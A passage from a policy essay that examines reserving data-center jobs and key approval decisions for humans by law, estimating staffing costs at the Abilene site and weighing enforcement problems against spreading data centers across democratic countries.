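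### Reserving jobs for people by law

Governments already reserve some jobs for people. In the United States, only a licensed operator may work a reactor's controls, and airlines must have at least two pilots in the cockpit. Such rules can remain after technology makes them unnecessary. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own gasoline since 1949, and Oregon kept a similar ban for about 70 years before dropping it in 2023.

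At Abilene's staffing levels, a country with 100 such data center campuses would need between 40,000 and 170,000 people. If AI had displaced millions of office workers, finding that many recruits would be easy, although training them as electricians or cooling engineers would take time. Reserving these jobs for humans would hardly slow growth. If the reserved jobs made up 1% of industrial work, output could grow 100-fold before workers ran short, provided enough people could learn them.

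Keeping this work human would cost more once robots became more reliable than people. If human maintenance kept the Abilene site offline for an extra 1% of the year, the idle equipment time would cost about $62 million, more than the pay of all 400 workers. In a nuclear plant or a virus laboratory, the extra mistakes could kill people, which would make a rule requiring human workers hard to defend.

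A cheaper approach is to let robots do the work and reserve certain decisions for people. The American military doesn't let anyone handle nuclear weapons alone, and a similar rule could require two people on site to approve any major change to a data center's power supply or security. Filling two posts around the clock takes about ten employees. At $100,000 each, they would cost $1 million a year, less than 0.02% of Abilene's yearly capital cost. But ten people are easier to bribe, threaten or replace than 400. The rule would also need equipment that can't run without their approval.

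Enforcing the rule is harder than paying for the staff. Companies could escape a broad ban on robots by building elsewhere, but a narrow rule gives them much less reason to move, since even by the larger estimate, Abilene's staff cost only 2.7% as much as the site. The most dangerous violator would be a ruler who wanted to escape the check and who might also control the inspectors.

A government could also obey such a rule for years and still not depend on its workers. If capable robots were available, it could replace strikers as quickly as Reagan replaced the controllers, or faster. So the rule would have to limit spare robots as well as require human staff. Inspectors can count technicians, but they would struggle to tell whether a software update could enable a shelf-stacking robot to maintain servers.

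Rules of this kind would therefore give the most protection while general-purpose robots were scarce, and less each year as factories made more of them. A check that doesn't depend on who does the repairs would last longer. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centers and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single government could control them all.
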